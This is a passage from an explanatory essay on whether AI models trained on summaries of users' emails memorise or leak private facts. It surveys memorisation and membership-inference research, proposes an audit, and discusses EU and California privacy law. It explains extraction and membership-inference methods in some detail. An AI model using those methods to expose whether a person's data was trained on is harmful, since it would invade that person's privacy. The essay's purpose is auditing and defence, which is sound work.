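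Google ran this test on Smart Compose, which finishes sentences for people writing in Gmail and was trained on the raw emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues inserted each canary between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The model showed no sign of memorising the rarest canaries. Even those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the researchers to extract them. This is encouraging, but Smart Compose was tiny by today's standards, and the canaries were random words, not facts about people.

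Exposure is also a poor measure for the facts that are easiest to guess. If Dana could have any of 30 illnesses, the exposure of her diagnosis can't exceed $\log_2 30\approx 4.9$ bits. Her phone number could score almost five times as high, though most people would rather reveal their phone number than a cancer diagnosis. An auditor should therefore compare the exposure of a diagnosis only with that of other diagnoses. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies exposure beyond language models, to models that predict people's movements.

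*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) lists three well-established causes of memorisation. Models memorise more when a passage repeats, when the model is larger, and when the prompt includes more of the original text. Researchers extracted training text, including personal details, from GPT-2 in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2023. Researchers have since studied what happens when a developer hides part of an example, rewords it or uses it in a different kind of training.

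### When the model can copy the answer

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, OpenAI, October 2026) comes close to testing Woodward's licence plate argument. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples whose correct response contained a secret code. In some examples the input also contained the code, and in others they had redacted it from the input. They computed the loss only on the response. After training, they removed the code from the input and measured how well the model remembered it.

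One model sorted customers' questions to a bank, and each planted example contained a four-digit reference. Another received screenshots and typed a longer code.

| Task | Code in the training input | Appearances of each code | Median exposure | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank questions | Visible | 64 | Below 1.2 | 13.29 |
| Bank questions | Redacted | 16 | 13.29 | 13.29 |
| Screenshots | Visible | 128 | 1.39 | 14.29 |
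| Screenshots | Redacted | 4 | 14.29 | 14.29 |

When the code was visible in the input, the models learned almost nothing about it, even after writing it out up to 128 times. Instead, they learned to copy it from the input. When the input contained a new code, the banking model copied it every time and the screenshot model copied it 91.2% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to look up a personal detail without storing it.

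The redacted rows show how much damage a filter can do if it removes a detail from the source but misses it in the answer. In the screenshot task, four appearances were enough for the typical code to reach the maximum. These rows also strengthen the case for keeping Dana's email in the example but excluding it from the loss, instead of training on the summary alone.

A summary that accompanies its source is rarely an exact copy, so Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried inputs that contained an altered version of the code. They reversed groups of characters, shifted each character along the alphabet, or did both, and told the model which changes to undo. After four appearances, median exposure was at most 1.9 with reversal alone, 3.05 with a shift of four places, and 8.76 with both a reversal of eight characters and a shift of four places. The model tended to memorise the answer more when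 it was harder to work out from the input.

If the same is true of facts about people, obvious inferences are safer to train on than ones that are hard to derive. Any current model can infer "cancer" from "oncology follow-up", so it would be unlikely to memorise the connection for Dana in particular. A pregnancy is harder to derive from scattered clues in a mailbox, so a model would be more likely to memorise that conclusion. But nobody has shown this for inferences. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that results for neat codes may not apply to abstract facts about a person, and that other prompts might recover codes their tests missed.

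### How rewording affects memorisation

Developers often remove repeated passages from training data, partly to reduce memorisation, but this can miss differently worded summaries of the same appointment. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such near-duplicates contribute to memorisation. They planted 100-token passages and altered copies of them in the training data of four small models. They then calculated how many exact copies each altered copy was worth in strengthening the model's memory of the original.

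| Altered copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.13 |

The researchers call this "mosaic memory" because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments. A common deduplication method deletes only exact matches of 50 tokens or more, so many of these fragments remain.

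Paraphrases contributed much less to memorisation than lightly edited copies, and most of their effect seems to have come from shared words. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 29 four-token sequences with the original, compared with about 8 for Llama's. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), which publicised the research, is misleading when it says that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. That is true of light edits but not of the paraphrases in the study.

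At these rates, twenty paraphrases of a sentence about Dana's treatment would lead to roughly as much memorisation as three to seven exact copies. This favours the developers less than it seems to, because Shilov and colleagues measured memory of one particular wording, and someone who wants to know whether Dana is ill doesn't care about the wording.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether models memorise the facts in their training text. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people, then tested whether they could answer the same questions about the other half.

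| What the model read about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| One biography, with its sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

The models trained on only one version of each biography could reproduce it almost perfectly but couldn't use it to answer a question. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times had the same problem.

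Allen-Zhu and Li found out why by training a simple classifier to identify facts from the model's internal activity as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed version of each biography, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. When the model had trained on reworded and reordered versions, the classifier identified the employer almost every time as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

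Further experiments support this finding. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with 20 million invented people and a billion-parameter model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of the biographies and again concludes that varied text is crucial for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorise sentences.

Rewording a passage makes a model less likely to repeat it but much more likely to be able to answer questions about it. Dana's email mentions her illness in one fixed sentence, whereas a year of summaries would mention it in different words, in different places, and next to different facts. To help a model learn rare but important information, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model rewrite it several times before training. A summariser that keeps rewording Dana's diagnosis could accidentally help a model learn it in the same way.

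Training on chats may make this worse, because an assistant's training data is full of questions and answers. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though its training data included only one biography of each person in that half.

But the experiment exaggerates the danger to any one user. The models were trained on little besides biographies and saw each one hundreds of times, while a commercial model might see each summary once among billions of other texts. The biographies also named everyone, and without names the models could not have linked the facts to particular people. If a filter replaces "Dana Whitlock" with "the user" in every summary, the model may learn that some users have cancer, but asking it about Dana should not reveal whether Dana does.

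How well this works depends on whether the filter repeatedly misses the same name. If Dana's name appeared once in each of twenty summaries and the misses were independent, OpenAI's public filter would have only a 6% chance of missing it twice or more. But a filter that misses an unusual name in one summary will probably miss it in the next, so the training data could contain many varied summaries that name the same person.

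### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How much a model memorises also depends on how the developer uses a conversation. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the text itself. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model can score the assistant's answers, so the assistant learns from the scores and never has to reproduce the text used to train the reward model. Direct preference learning uses no separate reward model and trains the assistant on pairs of better and worse answers.

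Pappu and colleagues compared these methods on invented programming examples, some containing file paths with people's names. They used a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemini for most of the tests and two Gemma models for direct preference learning.

| How the developer uses the examples | Whole examples memorised | Personal file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
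| Direct preference learning | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Below 0.5% | – |

The figure for prompts comes from a model trained on them 70 times. Memorisation rates for reward models and reinforcement learning were also low in tests with larger models and ordinary conversation data. A developer can therefore greatly reduce memorisation by using private conversations only to train a reward model. A "thumbs down" suits this method well, but a reviewer's improved answer is a more natural example for fine-tuning, where the risk of memorisation is much higher.

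Reinforcement learning does not reliably erase what a model memorised earlier. After reinforcement learning, one model still reproduced between 43% and 47% of the 319 examples it had memorised in fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a model on private summaries therefore can't count on later reinforcement learning to remove them.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for caution. The researchers compared text that open models generated freely with the models' published training data. A model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics reproduced some of its training questions word for word. During training, the probability of some questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, even though the training rewarded only correct solutions. The researchers could not explain this increase. These findings are compatible with Pappu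 and colleagues' low rates, because a small percentage of a large dataset can still be many examples.

Barbero and colleagues also found at least ten times as much memorised material when they compared texts by their embeddings instead of using the usual method of comparing their characters. In one case, a model reproduced an arithmetic problem, its correct answer and its explanation, but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. Comparing characters gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while comparing embeddings gave 0.99.

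Neither comparison is enough for private data. Comparing embeddings would catch a reworded diagnosis that a character comparison misses, but it could also treat two messages with different phone numbers as nearly identical, even though only one of the numbers is Dana's. Auditors of a model trained on summaries should also ask it questions about the planted facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and compare its answers with those of a model that was not trained on them.

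### How other people's data changes what leaks

An auditor who tests only Dana's records can still misjudge her risk, because that risk also depends on other people's records. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each one once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and checked at regular intervals which addresses it output in response to 25,000 unrelated prompts.

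The model did not reproduce some addresses straight after training on them, but did so later, when it was training on other people's. These delayed cases made up to a third of the memorisation in the settings the researchers tested. They usually involved a shared name, so training on one John could lead the model to reproduce another John's address. The researchers identified 177 addresses that had emerged late, removed text with overlapping names from the later training data, and repeated that stage of training. This time, only 10 of the 177 emerged.

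Adding more people's addresses to the training data increased the leakage of other people's addresses by as much as 7.5 times. Removing some addresses could also expose different ones. If Dana's sister Ruth opts out of training, what other users share could still cause the model to leak something it already learned about her.

The OpenAI experiment found a similar effect with codes. In the banking task, codes seen four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every planted code appeared four times, and 13.29, the maximum, when other codes appeared more often. In the screenshot task, the focal codes also became much more exposed when the researchers added other codes, though the focal codes kept the same positions in training. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same effect with facts. Adding varied biographies of a second group of people raised accuracy on a group with little text about them from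 4.4% to 86.8%. A model seems to learn more from a single biography after learning how biographies work from those of other people.

Audits are harder still because memorisation depends on when data appears in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the banking model on eight copies of each code, placed either early or late in training. When the size of the weight adjustments stayed constant, late codes had a median exposure of 13.29, compared with 3.68 for early ones. When the adjustments shrank over time, as they often do in practice, late codes had the lower median, at 1.32 compared with 8.76. A developer can therefore infer little from a reassuring audit about a model trained on a different schedule or with a different group of users.

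Most of these experiments used small models. *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data*, an opinion blog, describes a paper in which fine-tuning led some leading models to reproduce large amounts of text from copyrighted books. This suggests that later training can make commercial models reproduce data from earlier training too, though published books are much more likely than private emails to appear many times in that earlier data.

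### Facts assembled from scattered hints

A model can also learn a fact that none of its training examples states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". Each known city was more than 2,000 kilometres from the place it helped to locate, and no example named the place. After training, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, which country it was in, and what people ate there. It answered without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

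The same research found that models could work out from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased. The models were less reliable with complicated patterns, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are much stronger than both.

A filter that deletes every inference about health may not stop a model from learning a diagnosis. Suppose it removes "Dana has cancer" but keeps separate summaries about Dana parking at a hospital, finding cover for a class and buying a wig. A model could in principle combine these during training to infer the diagnosis, even though an auditor who searched the data for her illness would find nothing.

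This risk is probably still remote for most people. The researchers gave the model about 5,000 hints for each city, all with the same label, whereas Dana might leave twenty. Removing her name and account identifier from each summary would also break the link between the summaries. A model could more easily piece together facts about someone like a mayor. Thousands of residents, colleagues and relatives may mention the mayor to their assistants, and a filter designed to mask private individuals' names, like OpenAI's public one, may leave the mayor's name in every summary.

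## Whether a person's data can be detected through derived text

Even if a model never states Dana's diagnosis, membership inference may show that the developer trained on her data. This could reveal a lot if the model was trained only on conversations about cancer, but with a general assistant it reveals little, perhaps only that Dana uses it and left a setting on. Detection could also give Dana evidence that a company used her emails against her wishes. Derived data complicates both uses because neither Dana nor an attacker normally has the text used in training, and at best they have the original emails.

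### How the test works

Membership inference is a choice between two hypotheses: either the developer trained on a record or it didn't. The model's probability for the record is a poor guide by itself, because "See you on Thursday" is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it before. The attacker therefore compares the trained model with a reference model that never saw the record, such as the same model before fine-tuning. The score of a record $x$ is

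$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{trained}}(x)-\log p_{\text{reference}}(x).$$

If the trained model gives Dana's email 20 times the probability that the reference model gives it, the score is $\ln 20\approx 3.0$. The attacker picks a threshold and declares that every record scoring above it was in the training data.

The true positive rate is the share of training records ("members") that the attacker flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker flags. Raising the score threshold for flagging a record lowers both. To compare attacks without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

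Another measure, $\mu$, treats the scores of non-members as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of members as the same curve shifted upwards by $\mu$. It follows that

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(\text{true positive rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false positive rate}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For an attack that catches 75% of members and wrongly flags 25% of non-members, $\mu=0.674-(-0.674)\approx 1.35$.

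That is equivalent to an AUC of 0.83. If the attacker raises the threshold until the attack flags only 1% of non-members, it flags only about 16% of members. In a group of 10,000 people that includes 100 members, it would flag about 16 members and 99 non-members, so about six in seven of the people flagged would be non-members.

### What leaks through synthetic text

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, studied an attacker who has synthetic text but no access to the model that generated it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on film reviews or news articles, then used it to generate a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They prepared 1,000 canaries and planted about half of them in the training data, with 12 copies of each.

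The paper's best attack on the synthetic text used a simple method. It counted how often each word followed another, used the counts to estimate the probability of each canary, and compared this with estimates made the same way from four reference models' text. Another attack searched for the synthetic passages most similar to the canary.

| What the attacker uses | AUC, film reviews | AUC, news |
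|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model | 0.91–0.999 | 0.99–0.999 |
| Word pairs in the synthetic text | 0.62–0.74 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Similar passages in the synthetic text | 0.53–0.60 | 0.51–0.59 |

A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the private dataset to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model. A real attacker would probably do worse, because the attacker in this test knew the rest of the dataset and how the researchers had trained the model.

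Copied phrases explain little of the signal. In one version of the test, which used 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews if the model had trained on it, compared with 28.0 if it hadn't. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 either way. One exception was the canary that the attack identified most confidently. It contained the web page text "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row, and the synthetic reviews repeated that text.

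The choice of canary strongly affects such an audit. Auditors usually plant very unusual text, since models memorise it most distinctly. Meeus and colleagues found that the strangest canaries left almost no trace in synthetic text, presumably because a model writing a film review is unlikely to produce gibberish. Canaries that began like an ordinary review and then turned strange worked better. On film reviews, the AUC was 0.76 when 30 of a canary's 50 words came from a real review, compared with 0.67 when none did.

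Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) built a much stronger attack in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on Enron emails with 3,000 planted canaries, and held out another 3,000 as controls. A language model set to choose words more randomly than usual wrote most types of canary, so many read like slightly odd office emails. In the main test, each planted canary appeared ten times.

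The fine-tuned model then wrote 100,000 synthetic emails, and the researchers trained a second model on them. They used this second model to compute $s(x)$ for every canary. The idea is that an influence too faint to see in any single email can add up in the second model's weights. (This may be related to the finding that models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated text.)

The word-pair attack, using only this synthetic dataset, reached a $\mu$ of 0.11 to 0.27, depending on the type of canary. The second model reached 0.61 to 2.52, and for one type it detected 33% of the planted canaries at a false positive rate of 1%. When the canaries were real Enron emails, which are closest to what Dana might write, $\mu$ was 1.45 and the attack detected 12%. Detection was much harder with three copies than with ten. With three, $\mu$ was at most 0.70 and the attack never detected more than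 3%, but this test didn't include real emails.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume generated text is safe to release. Although the second model had trained only on synthetic emails, it could sometimes complete the next ten tokens of a planted canary, exactly or nearly so, when given the first 50. They also conclude that releasing the synthetic emails while withholding the fine-tuned model still gave "a significant degree of privacy protection". When the attack was run on the fine-tuned model itself, it could identify some types of canary perfectly.

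The second model is also a fair stand-in for an assistant that a developer trains on synthetic emails. The audit suggests that such an assistant would carry a detectable trace of an email that appeared ten times in the original data, and a much fainter trace of one that appeared three times. But the experiment was a harsh test of privacy, because canaries made up 6.4% of the original training data and the second model trained on the synthetic emails five times.

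### Text written with the source in view

An assistant's summary differs from the synthetic text in both audits, where a canary could affect the text only through the weights of a model trained on it along with tens or hundreds of thousands of other records. Gemini has Dana's email in its context window when it writes its summary, so it can copy her name and the time of her appointment after seeing them once. Summaries of short emails should therefore leak more than synthetic emails do. A vague summary of the task might leak less.

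No published study appears to have tested whether a private email can be detected in a model trained on an assistant's summary of it. The closest work is on copyright. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined whether a developer could hide its use of protected text by training only on rewritten versions. They had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia articles in a lyrical style and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the results. A simple detection test using the original articles had an AUC of 1.000 when the model had trained on the originals, but only 0.539 when it had trained on the rewrites.

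They then tried to recover the signal by guessing the style. Their method rewrites sample sentences in 23 styles, such as lyrics or instructions, and shortlists the styles whose text the model continues most confidently. It then picks the style that works best for detection and refines the rewriting instructions. In tests on another model with a range of rewriting styles, five standard attacks had average AUCs of 0.62 to 0.69 with the original articles and 0.68 to 0.77 with the new rewrites. When the model had trained on neither the originals nor any rewrites, the AUCs stayed near 0.5, so the search wasn't creating false evidence.

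An assistant would be easier to attack, because the style of its summaries is easy to observe. An attacker with one of Dana's emails could ask the same assistant to summarise it, then test the summary instead of the email.

Ertan, Böge and colleagues used plainer paraphrases in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026). They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of text, then ran membership inference attacks on it using the originals. The strongest attack compared the model with a reference model.

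| What the model trained on | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
| Paraphrases | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| Paraphrases without names, numbers or dates | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% |

Removing names, numbers and dates without paraphrasing helped only a little. The table shows results for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights, attacks could still reach an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrasing. Some of the remaining signal may come from headings, citations and code, which the basic paraphrasing method left unchanged.

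The models still learned from the paraphrases. On a test about the texts, models trained on paraphrases scored 52.8 on average, compared with 49.5 for models trained on the originals and 47.8 for the model before fine-tuning. The differences are small, but they fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that rewording helps a model learn facts. A model may therefore have learned what was in Dana's emails even if its developer reports that nobody can detect them in it.

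Rewriting also makes it harder for Dana to prove that a developer used her data. Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference alone can't be sufficient evidence in a copyright dispute, because the accused developer could have paraphrased the text before training. A privacy complaint would face the same problem, even if the developer had summarised her emails for innocent reasons.

### The dispute over pretrained models

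These attacks all targeted fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about whether membership inference works on pre-training, where a model may see a document only once among trillions of tokens. Many early successes came from flawed tests that used older documents as members and newer ones as non-members, so simple programs could tell the two groups apart without using the model.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack requires training many reference models. It worked better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

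Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment so far, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The version OLMo's developer had already released was an almost ideal reference, because it had trained on the same data in the same order except for the insertions.

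When the model saw the inserted document only once, that document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. The attack had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Without a reference model, no attack had an AUC above 0.57. One exposure therefore has a measurable effect, but it is usually too small to identify an individual document.

Some types of document were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the attack detected 52% of posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Banaei and colleagues attribute this to the posts being short and formulaic, as an assistant's summaries may reasonably be described too. Detection also rose with repetition, from 6% of papers the model had been trained on once to 41% of those it had been trained on four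 times and 79% of those it had been trained on eight times, although these are rough figures from about 100 pairs each.

The trace a document leaves fades as training continues. Documents inserted early in the training stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of it. Post-training removed less, and 89% of the average effect remained after the developer's full recipe.

These tests can mislead, because the new model also got better at predicting scientific papers it had never seen, after training on many similar ones. This shared gain was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from inserting a particular paper. Likewise, a model trained on thousands of other people's appointment reminders would probably give Dana's email a higher probability even if the developer never used it. To avoid a false accusation, she would need to compare her email with similar ones that she knew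 were not in the training data. She would also need a good reference model and access to token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

### From one record to one person

An attacker who is interested in Dana doesn't need any of the emails that the developer used. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed that other emails from the same person can be enough. Their attack averages the scores of $m$ fresh samples:

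$$\hat T=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s(x_i).$$

Researchers fine-tuned a small model on data from some users and tested whether an attack could distinguish those users from others left out of the training data. The AUC was 0.88 for Enron employees, 0.66 for news sites (each site counted as a user) and 0.56 for people on Reddit. With only one fresh email from an Enron employee, the attack reached 0.73. It works because one person's emails tend to share names, subjects and signatures. Even adding the same five-token phrase to all of a news site's articles raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.69.

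The Enron result exaggerates the risk to a user of a popular assistant, since the dataset had only 136 senders and each supplied a large share of it. Kandpal and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a user's average score is at most

$$\alpha_u\,\chi^2(D_u\,\|\,D_{-u}),$$

where $\alpha_u$ is the user's share of the training data and $\chi^2$ measures how much that user's text differs from everyone else's. If Dana supplied one ten-millionth of the data, her emails would have to be extraordinarily unusual to give her away. However, the formula assumes that the model learns the overall pattern of the data perfectly, so it leaves out memorisation of particular records.

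Limiting how much each user contributes is an effective defence. For artificial users planted among the news sites, the detection AUC fell from 0.77 when each contributed 100 documents to almost chance when each contributed five. Applying differential privacy to individual emails reduced the AUC on the Enron emails from 0.88 to between 0.65 and 0.68. Some signal remained because the formal guarantee covered each email rather than each person.

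Summarising would remove Dana's signature and most of her writing style, but it could keep the people, places and illnesses she writes about. How much of the user-level signal would survive is unknown. Weak evidence from many summaries could add up. If each of twenty summaries had a $\mu$ of 0.3 and their errors were independent, averaging them would give a $\mu$ of $0.3\times\sqrt{20}\approx 1.34$, about the same as the attack that identifies 75% of members with a 25% false positive rate. The actual $\mu$ would probably be lower, because twenty summaries about one person are far from independent.

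### A test for summary pipelines

A developer could measure all this without putting any real user at risk:

1. Invent 6,000 users, each with a mailbox of ordinary emails and one private fact, such as one of 30 illnesses. Choose half of them at random for training and keep the rest as controls.
2. Ask the assistant questions that require the private email. Do this once for some users and three, ten or thirty times for others. Save the summaries, thinking steps and answers, and put them through the usual filter.
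3. Train separate copies of a model on the raw emails, on the summaries alone, and on the summaries with the emails present but masked. Mix in the same ordinary data each time, and train one more copy on the ordinary data alone as a reference.
4. Attack each copy with the original emails, with fresh summaries of them, and with other emails from the same invented users. Also ask it directly which illness each user has, since the attacks can miss facts learned from reworded text.
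5. Publish the share of users detected at a 1% false positive rate, for each number of requests.

The private facts should appear in natural emails. A summariser might drop a canary made of random words, or quote it in full because it looks odd, and neither would reveal much about how it treats a message from an oncology clinic. The copy trained on raw emails is used to check that the attack works. If the attack can't detect users even in that copy, its failure to detect people through summaries isn't evidence that summarising protects them.

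The large control group also matters. With 3,000 controls, a false positive rate of 1% means 30 people. With 100 controls it means one person, so a single unusual mailbox could change the result.

A large developer can afford to run this test. Each fine-tuning run of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma took Mitchell and colleagues about four hours on 32 of Google's chips. Academic researchers could run a version of the test with an open model, but only Google can run it with the summaries, filters and training methods it uses for Gemini. The most useful comparison would be between copies of the model trained on raw emails and copies trained on summaries. If the attacks detect nearly as many people through the summaries, Google's promise not to train "directly" on the inbox does little to hide whose emails it used.

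## Whether privacy law and consent cover inferences

Suppose Google's training data contains the line "Dana Whitlock probably has cancer", and Dana complains to a privacy regulator. Most privacy law applies only to personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The regulator would have to decide whether the line is Dana's personal data, whether a model trained on it is also personal data, and what legal basis Google had for training on it. The European Union, under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and California, under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), have gone furthest in answering these questions.

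### Inferences as personal data in the EU

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable ...". The information needn't be true, and the person needn't have supplied it. But it has to relate to the person, and someone has to be able to identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on both conditions, and some of its rulings interpret the definition more broadly than others.

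The ruling that helps developers most is *YS* (2014). People who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal notes in which officials analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about an applicant in the notes were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. An applicant can check facts and have them corrected. Access to the analysis would help the applicant scrutinise the administration, which is not the purpose of data protection law. A company could argue by analogy that Dana's email is her data, but the conclusions its model draws from it are the company's own analysis.

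*Nowak* (2017) makes that argument much harder to sustain. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It said that opinions and assessments are personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. "Dana probably has cancer" is therefore personal data on the basis of its content alone. The Court did not overrule *YS*, so a model's general reasoning about what oncology appointments mean may still fall outside the definition.

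The latest ruling, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), concerns identification. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), the case began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It collected their comments and replaced their names with codes that only the Board could match to the names. It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the commenters that it would do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Board had breached its duty to inform them.

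Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB CJEU's contextual approach to pseudonymised data* reports that a lower court partly annulled that finding because Deloitte had no realistic or lawful way to identify anyone. The Court of Justice set the annulment aside. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) lists three holdings: personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, coded data is not always personal data for whoever receives it, and the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) adds that courts must judge this duty from the collecting organisation's viewpoint.

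The same conversation can therefore be personal data for Google but not for a contractor who reviews it after Google has disconnected it from Dana's account. Google must still tell her, when it collects the data, who may receive it. Disconnecting the conversation also doesn't help much if the text itself identifies her, as the email about the church organ and the lifeboat service would. Lermen and colleagues' agent could identify most people from nameless profiles for a few dollars each, and it would be odd to say that nobody is reasonably likely to run such a cheap search.

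### Sensitive facts and California's rule

The GDPR bans the use of some kinds of data, including data about health and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. In *OT* (2022), the Court of Justice extended this ban to sensitive facts that people can infer from ordinary ones. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing sensitive data because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it.

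In a 2024 ruling about an online pharmacy, the Court went further and held that an order for non-prescription medicine is health data even though the customer may be buying it for someone else. So an inference doesn't have to be certain to count as health data. A probable pregnancy inferred from a pharmacy receipt and a few other clues could well qualify, and perhaps the receipt does too.

Under these rulings, the distinction between raw and derived data matters little. Dana's email about her oncology appointment is health data, and so is the inference that she has cancer. The rulings also show why Solove thinks special categories are unworkable. If everything that supports an inference about health is health data, then a large part of any mailbox is health data.

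The CCPA, California's privacy law, counts inferences as personal information. In a March 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded that a business must disclose an inference at the consumer's request if it drew the inference from one of the kinds of information the law lists and uses it to create a profile of the consumer's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. This applies whether the inference was based on public records, bought data or the consumer's own purchases. The business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm. A business that worked out a customer's fuller postcode to deliver a parcel would not have to disclose it, because it isn't profiling the customer.

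This test suits advertising better than model training. If Google stores in Gemini's memory that Dana is a cancer patient and uses this to adapt later answers, it has profiled her. If the sentence "Dana is a cancer patient" is in a training set, Google could argue that it is improving a model, not profiling her. She could reply that a sentence with her name and illness is personal information under the Act's general definition, whatever Google uses it for. That argument works only if the filter missed her name or the other details identify her. The Attorney General's opinion doesn't bind the courts, although they tend to give such opinions weight.

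### Whether the model is personal data

Even if every training example is personal data, the finished model might not be. If the model does contain personal data, a company that obtains a copy needs a legal basis even to store or share it, and people like Dana can exercise their rights over it.

The data protection authority in Hamburg argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model processes a name like "Whitlock" only as fragments, or tokens, such as "Wh", "it" and "lock". Training adjusts weights that represent how tokens relate to each other across the whole dataset, and no token or weight refers to an individual in the way that an IP address or a car's chassis number can. The model generates any sentence about Dana afresh. The authority also doubted that extraction attacks were practical enough to change this conclusion.

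It concluded that people can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. It also concluded that a company may lawfully use a model even if the developer broke the law in training it, though the developer remains liable for the training.

The argument's weak point is its inference that a model storing only fragments contains no personal data. A compressed file can store a name without containing it in readable form. The relevant test is whether someone can recover the information, and OpenAI's experiments with secret codes suggest that this is sometimes possible. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich rejected a similar argument in a copyright case against OpenAI, holding that a model's weights can contain a copy of memorised song lyrics. That ruling doesn't settle what counts as personal data.

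The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different approach from Hamburg's in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the request of the Irish authority. A model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous, and regulators have to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, it has to pass two tests, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

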